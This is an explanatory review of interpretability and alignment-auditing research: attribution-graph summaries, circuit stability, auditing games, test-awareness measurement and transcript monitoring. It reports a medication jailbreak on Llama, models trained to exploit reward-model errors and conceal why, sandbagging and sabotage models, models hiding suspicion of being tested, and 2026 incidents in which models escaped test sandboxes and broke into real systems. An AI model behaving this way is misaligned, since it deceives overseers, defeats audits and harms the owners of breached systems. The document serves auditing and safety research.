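A second experiment concerned a jailbreak for Llama 3.1 8B. In the prompt, the user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. The model gave harmful advice, such as taking all five, in 28 per cent of its answers. Arora and colleagues sorted the relevant neurons into 20 groups and measured how often the model gave harmful advice when they switched a group off or doubled its activations.

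| Label | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The groups' labels all sound plausible, but reading them would not have shown which were accurate. Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group made the model far more dangerous, as its label suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection", which should also protect the user, eliminated the harmful advice. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful advice instead of reducing it. The team suspects that the "urgent medication reminders" group is really involved in following instructions generally.

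### Asking a model to sort the descriptions

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) looked for the simplest method that would work. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each latent from five example texts and the words the latent promotes. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and proposes groups. It assigns the remaining latents to groups in batches, then merges or drops groups. This costs three to six cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 latents.

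The results were compared with 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a model was given a description of a group and had to pick, from ten latents, the one that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group.

| Grouping | Latents grouped | Groups | Right latent | Right texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
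| Automatic, top 50 latents | 27 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all latents | 208 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

These tests measure readability. The first test also suits the automatic method unusually well, because GPT-5 mini formed the groups by comparing the same kind of descriptions the test uses. On the texts, people and the model did about equally well.

Patel and colleagues ran a causal test on 100 questions about state and national capitals. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling it raised that probability. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture known structure. The method ignores where each latent sits in the network and which latents affect which, so it discards much of the graph's structure.

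The method's low cost makes it practical to search through more graphs than people could annotate themselves. The team annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had another model choose ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although there was no mention of water in the text, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

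### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an automated system that appeared competitive with experts on six published circuits. Judging such a system by whether it recovers expert findings can mislead, because expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and a language model may have memorised or guessed the published finding. The paper proposes testing whether components are functionally interchangeable, which requires no expert answer.

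The Dallas question is a particularly poor test of whether the three grouping methods agree, because all three used it or questions like it, and anyone could guess that an explanation should mention Texas. The swap experiments avoid this problem because guessing the label correctly does not make the wrong latents change the answer.

Other ways of condensing latents also lack a causal test. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) selects latents related to biology and uses a hierarchy of concepts to collapse dense graphs into supernodes. It checks whether the result follows the chapters of a biology textbook and whether people can read it. A graph can match a textbook's organisation without matching how the model uses the concepts.

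### Whether the same parts recur

If the condensed graph for every new prompt needs different parts, researchers will have a summary of how the model handles each prompt but no general account of how it does the task.

Li and Subramani (2026) studied this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10 per cent of parts with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

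They asked how much of each example's circuit the task circuit covered, and whether removing a task's own circuit did more damage than removing another task's. The table gives averages for Gemma 2 2B, with damage as a share of the model's original accuracy.

| Parts | Coverage of each example | Extra damage from own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91% or more | None |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
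| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Large parts recur because every task needs them, so they reveal little about any one task. Neurons and latents are specific to the task, but most of those used on one example don't recur on the next. The other four models showed the same contrast between large parts and neurons, but Li and Subramani tested latents only in Gemma.

In each example, between 10,700 and 31,100 latents had a nonzero attribution score. The task circuit averaged 226 latents, about a tenth as many as the neuron circuit, with similar effects on accuracy. But a circuit condensed this much can leave out the latents that determine the answer. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. When Li and Subramani instead removed each example's own top latents, the probability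 of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the ones that select the name vary between examples.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to shorten an explanation by keeping only the latents that recur, but it is less of a problem for supernodes. Texas latents and California latents are different, so this measure treats them as unrelated, even though both can serve as "the state" in the same two-step process. To show that a mechanism recurs, researchers would have to compare the roles of latents across prompts, which the swaps between states begin to do.

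The choice of attribution method is a more awkward problem, because it can alter a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared RelP with a method that uses integrated gradients. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined heads and MLPs, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

### When equivalent examples give different circuits

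Circuits also depend on which examples researchers happen to choose. A circuit for recognising crocodiles may change if researchers replace a few photographs with equally good ones, and a circuit found using photographs of crocodiles on land may fail on crocodiles in water. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy that works with any search method.

The method runs the search on 1,000 random versions of the set of examples. In the image experiments, it creates each version by deleting each example with a probability of 60 per cent. A part stays in the circuit if it appears in almost all the results, with a threshold of 95 per cent in the image experiments. Parts with mixed results are marked undecided and left out of the final circuit.

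This guarantees that the decisions will stay the same after up to a certain number of additions, deletions or replacements among the examples. For a voting threshold t and a deletion probability p, the number is log(1.5 − t)/log p, rounded down. With the settings for images, that is log 0.55/log 0.6, or about 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting 99 per cent of the examples each time would raise the number to 59, but the search would then have to start with a large set.

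The stable circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, they had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than ordinary circuits on three tasks, with no loss of accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt. In an image classifier, the stable circuit for digital watches left out neurons that responded to hands and wrists. Some of the size of ordinary circuits therefore comes from chance features of the sample, and researchers can remove this excess.

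The image results need careful reading, though, because the stable circuits classified 95 per cent of images correctly and the full model only 78 per cent. A faithful circuit must behave as the model does, so one that outperforms the model is not faithful. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. Voting also can't remove a bias that all the examples share.

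### How length affects the people who check

People have to check a condensed explanation, and experiments suggest that its length mainly makes checking slower. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people for six experiments about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants read a set of rules and decided whether a recommendation followed from them.

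Each extra line of rules added about 3.8 seconds in the food experiments and 3.3 in the medical ones. Each new concept, such as defining "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", added 8.4 and 4.6 seconds. People were also 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's meaning where it was needed instead of defining it on a separate line.

Accuracy changed little, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and had excluded those who failed the practice questions. The longest explanation had ten lines, so we can't infer from the results how people cope with hundreds of nodes.

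A supernode replaces many lines with one new concept. If the concept is "Texas", the reader already knows it and probably saves time. But the reader has to work out what a label such as "ridiculous-to-introductory" means, and anyone verifying it must go back to the neurons underneath, so condensing a graph may not reduce the time needed to check it, even though it makes the graph quicker to read.

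Newer studies have looked at language models' written explanations of their own reasoning. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), long explanations overwhelmed people who were looking for errors, and corrections and branches made the logic hard to follow. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats with 50 people, who preferred explanations organised into plans or subproblems but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred led to more false alarms, and to high trust with little willingness to verify.

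*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors to notice. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. This is worrying because condensing a graph shortens the explanation by leaving things out.

### When a model writes the summary

Arora and colleagues argue that language models will be essential for describing circuits in words, even if researchers learn to reverse-engineer networks completely. They are probably right, given how many nodes need labels. But attribution graphs were appealing partly because people would not have to rely on a model's account of how a model works. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, language models do all the labelling and grouping and also grade the result. A mistake at any step can produce a label that still looks clear and sensible to the reader. Natural language autoencoders,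 which describe activations directly in words, carry the same risk.

Fixed rules reduce reliance on language models. In probe prompting, a researcher can trace every assignment to the threshold that produced it, although a language model still writes the prompts.

Interventions give stronger evidence about a label, because the model that wrote it has no influence over the result. A program can check whether the answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. In the medical experiment, another language model judged which answers were harmful, but a person could check its judgments by reading the 50 answers for each setting. These tests are most convincing when researchers write down the predicted change beforehand and also intervene on matched random parts for comparison.

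Intervening on the groups in a summary can't reveal a mechanism that the summary omits, but the graph does show how much is missing. For the Dallas prompt, the eight automatic supernodes carry 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer, and the five hand-made ones carry 30 per cent.

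## What long explanations can and cannot do for a safety audit

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives or other dangerous dispositions. A condensed graph can be useful in an audit even if it accounts for only half of the influence behind an answer. One node may lead auditors to a hidden objective, and once an experiment confirms it, they have little need for the rest of the graph. But if they find nothing, they can't rule out a hidden objective, because it could be in the missing half.

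Auditors need only one true lead that they can test to show that a model has a dangerous disposition, but ruling out such dispositions requires them to cover nearly everything that could contain one.

The chance that a model with a clean audit result is faulty depends heavily on the tool's coverage, meaning the share of faults it catches. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain kind of fault, and the auditors' tool never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault. If the tool catches half of them, 950 models get a clean result, and 50 of those, or about 5.3 per cent, are faulty. If it catches nine in ten, 910 models get a clean result, and 10 of those, or about 1.1 per cent, are faulty. To reduce that to 0.1 per cent, the tool would have to catch just over 99 per cent of such faults.

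Nobody knows how often any interpretability tool would catch a real hidden objective, so researchers estimate it from tests with planted ones.

### A model that wants high scores

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that scores their answers in imitation of human judges. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

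- Documents written by a model taught it that reward models really do make all 52 errors.
- Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them.
- In parallel, it learned never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model went on to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit. Nothing else connected the 52 behaviours, so the researchers could be confident that the model was pursuing high scores.

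Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The data mattered so much because a small part of it described the errors. A team that found those documents could copy the list of errors or ask the model about reward models. Auditors also found clues in ordinary conversation. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, and when auditors began its answer with what looked like a private note, the rest of the answer sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

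The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE latents until they found one that responded to text about reward model errors. Anthropic later put the same prompt into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the incriminating documents equally well. This weakened the initial impression that the SAE method had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

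The SAE did help in a different test. Auditors who search for the chocolate omelette find only other recipes. But the latents active while the model wrote that recipe included some for reward model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Auditors could therefore trace an odd recipe to its cause using a handful of latents from a huge dictionary. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice. There were only four teams, and a real fault may have no set of documents that explains it.

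### Replaying the game with AI auditors

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42 per cent. SAEs and semantic search were both key to winning.

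However, the SAE that helped the agents had been trained on text that included the made-up documents about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents failed when they had an SAE trained without those documents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), both trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had latents for individual behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward model error, the idea that connects them. Without access to training data, agents using the NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3 per cent. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under audit, so it already contained some of that model's knowledge.

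Agents that could search only the text from the model's pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text) did better than agents that could search everything. Those with access to everything assumed the fault came from later training and looked mainly there. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and for them the NLA was close to a distraction.

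### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Results from one model may not hold for others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring to users. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or demonstrations of it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

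The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and the team gave it one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool used a helper model, and no activations, to write many varied texts for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

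SAEs gave little benefit overall. The table shows how the five tools that used the model's internals, averaged together, changed the success rate.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

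One tool, with a success rate of 22.3 per cent, lowers these averages. It steered the model towards honesty, but the model then often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

SAEs made a large difference in one case, where a model opposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE, because it saw latents about AI governance and asked about policy. With three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and the other two used helper models but not the audited model's internals. In another case, the model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. SAE latents pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed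 the cheating.

The SAE tool collected the 50 strongest latents at every token of 50 prompts, which would be 50,000 entries even if each prompt had only 20 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output too long and noisy for the agent, so they had a language model discard the tokens whose latents had no common theme.

### What it costs to look for leads

Suppose a dictionary has ten million latents and an automatic filter flags 0.1 per cent of them as possibly relevant to safety. At two minutes each, one person would need about 333 hours, or a little over eight working weeks, to inspect the 10,000 flagged latents. Inspecting all ten million would take that person about 160 years.

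Eight weeks may be acceptable for finding leads. The auditors can begin with the most suspicious latents and stop once a lead passes a test. If a latent is missing, they lose one chance of success, but the leads they do find are unaffected.

Testing false leads can take longer than the reading. If 100 of the 10,000 latents still look suspicious after inspection and each takes a day to test, the testing takes more than twice as long as the inspection. In *AuditBench*, false leads also took the place of useful work. Agents that received summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, questioned the model about a third as often as agents without the summaries.

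### Explaining something that has already happened

Auditors who already have a strange answer from a model know which prompt to study. A graph with hundreds of nodes then takes them hours rather than weeks to work through, and its error nodes show where the explanation has gaps.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could have been a sign of deception.

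An NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original question, and they outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's result. This is good evidence about where the answer came from, but the evidence about intent is weaker. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the team took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

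Early versions of the model also sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA texts suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a non-native English speaker. The team followed this lead by looking for faulty training data, and confirmed it when they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

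Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the NLA was needed. In *Would this change your answer?*, they looked at four of the published NLA cases, including these two, and found that Claude Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

They also ran a much larger test on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system looks for odd answers to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 out of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b". A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

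Karvonen and colleagues then showed a predictor model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, or for any of the three predictor families.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, NLA texts stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This may explain why the same tools do better on planted faults. A planted fault often appears as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a recipe, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt and looks like the rest of the context.

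This result doesn't cover attribution graphs, which record how latents affect one another. The predictors also weren't allowed to change activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. These longer explanations might therefore succeed where a list of active latents failed, but nobody has shown this on natural behaviour at a similar scale. Editing the prompt is the better method when auditors can do it. The case for internal tools is strongest when no clean edit exists, for instance when auditors want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

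### Models that notice the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic subtracted a simple steering vector for being in a test. Anthropic's safety report on the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, also covers changes inside the model during training, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful for studying these. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often during the later stages of training. Anthropic also used SAE latents, along with contrasting prompts, to suppress test awareness.

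According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then mentioned being tested much less often but was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

The internal evidence gave good reason to think that recognising tests influenced some of the model's behaviour, but it could not show how well the model would behave in general if it never suspected it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

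Anthropic reports that in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, NLAs found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, though the model never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away.

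The measure can also miss suspicion that the model has written down. In a test where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning. The researchers sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each answer, and even tokens next to a written suspicion gave no sign of it.

### Watching for trouble during training and use

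Monitoring means checking large numbers of transcripts for known warning signs. It needs only a few latents, so the dictionary's length hardly matters once someone has chosen which latents to watch.

*Section 4b*, one of a set of published notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a program Anthropic used while training the model. The program sampled training transcripts and flagged those in the top 1 per cent for latents related to concepts such as deception or cheating on a task. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour. In an example from *White-Box Interpretability*, another of these notes, a latent for guilt and shame was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Because the word "dishonest" appeared in the transcript, a monitor that reads only text might also have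 caught this.

False alarms matter most for this use because their number grows with the number of transcripts. A threshold at the top 1 per cent flags 10,000 transcripts in every million, even if all of them are harmless, so each alarm must be quick to check. NLAs take too much compute for monitoring on this scale, since they write hundreds of tokens about every activation they read. The monitor will also miss a new kind of misbehaviour if the dictionary has no latent for it.

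The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 show that a search can easily miss something, even when the search doesn't require interpretability. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Its researchers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

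A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a separate batch of transcripts, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts and turned to internal evidence later, when it tried to explain them. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the September assessment drew on repeated sampling from the transcripts, tests outside the original context and analysis of activations. Activations could help determine whether a model realised that its targets were real, which it might not write down. But they were one of three kinds of evidence, and Anthropic also gave METR, an independent organisation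 that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation.

### What a clean result is worth

The hardest use of a long explanation is certifying that a model has no dangerous fault. To test a method for this, researchers have to include sound models as well as faulty ones.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had auditors try to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three had only harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one model correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. Once they could also train the models, they got two out of five right. The auditors tried SAEs only after learning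 the answers. The results were promising, but Taylor and colleagues do not consider them strong evidence that the auditors would have won the game with SAEs.

False alarms also make a clean result weaker evidence that a model is sound. If a tool flags half of all faulty models and half of all sound ones, a model with a 10 per cent chance of a fault still has a 10 per cent chance after a clean result.

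Auditors who looked only at behaviour did much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, which a researcher used to identify all five models correctly within two hours.

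The tester's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had flagged the right transcripts for the other two, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. Long behavioural records therefore raise the same difficulty as long attribution graphs, and an auditor who reads only the summary may mistake it for a clean result.

An audit that uses an SAE can miss a fault in more ways. It catches a fault only if the dictionary contains a relevant latent, the filter flags it and a person sees what it means. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps succeed 60, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The audit then catches about 34 per cent of faults, and a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 to 6.9 per cent. Even if the person never overlooked anything, the audit would catch only 48 per cent, and a clean result would still leave a 5.5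 per cent chance of a fault. More reading can't make up for latents that the dictionary lacks. Absorption makes this worse, since a latent with the right label may be inactive in the cases that matter.

The catch rate on a new model is also uncertain. Averaged across all the tools in *AuditBench*, agents succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, and an auditor would not know which kind the new model resembled. Compact proofs avoid this problem by covering every possible input, but so far they give useful guarantees only for tiny models.

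Developers can sometimes remove a possible fault without finding out whether it exists. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

### The case for partial coverage

Defenders of large dictionaries can accept all this and still argue that an incomplete tool is worth having, because behavioural tests are incomplete too and an internal tool may catch what they miss. Results from Opus 4.6 offer some support for this. The NLA found signs of test awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the suspicion never appeared in the model's output.

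How much this helps depends on whether the two methods miss different faults. Suppose again that the chance of a fault is 10 per cent, and that behavioural tests and an internal tool each catch half of all faults without false alarms. If their misses are independent, together they catch three-quarters of faults, and a clean result on both leaves a 2.7 per cent chance of a fault. If they miss the same faults, the chance is 5.3 per cent, the same as after one clean result.

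Auditors therefore have to make sure that their methods are independent. If they run an SAE only on the prompts from their behavioural tests, both methods will miss a fault that those prompts don't trigger. The same quirk can also mislead both methods. In the sandbagging game, harmless quirks made sound models look suspicious in the transcripts and also set off the probes.

Developers must also avoid training a model to lower the tool's readings, or it may learn to hide the fault from the tool without losing it. The tool's output should not depend on the honesty of the model under audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs may meet this requirement because their training rewards them for describing the activations fully, even when the model would lie. But in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, researchers began training an NLA for a small model on entirely implausible statements.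 It reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary NLAs, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

Finally, it helps to collect each kind of evidence separately before combining it. *AuditBench* agents that received Petri's summaries found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents using chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 for chat alone. An auditor who ran both kinds of agent and pooled their findings could keep the better result on each behaviour. Giving every agent the summaries would lose many of the leads that chat alone produced.
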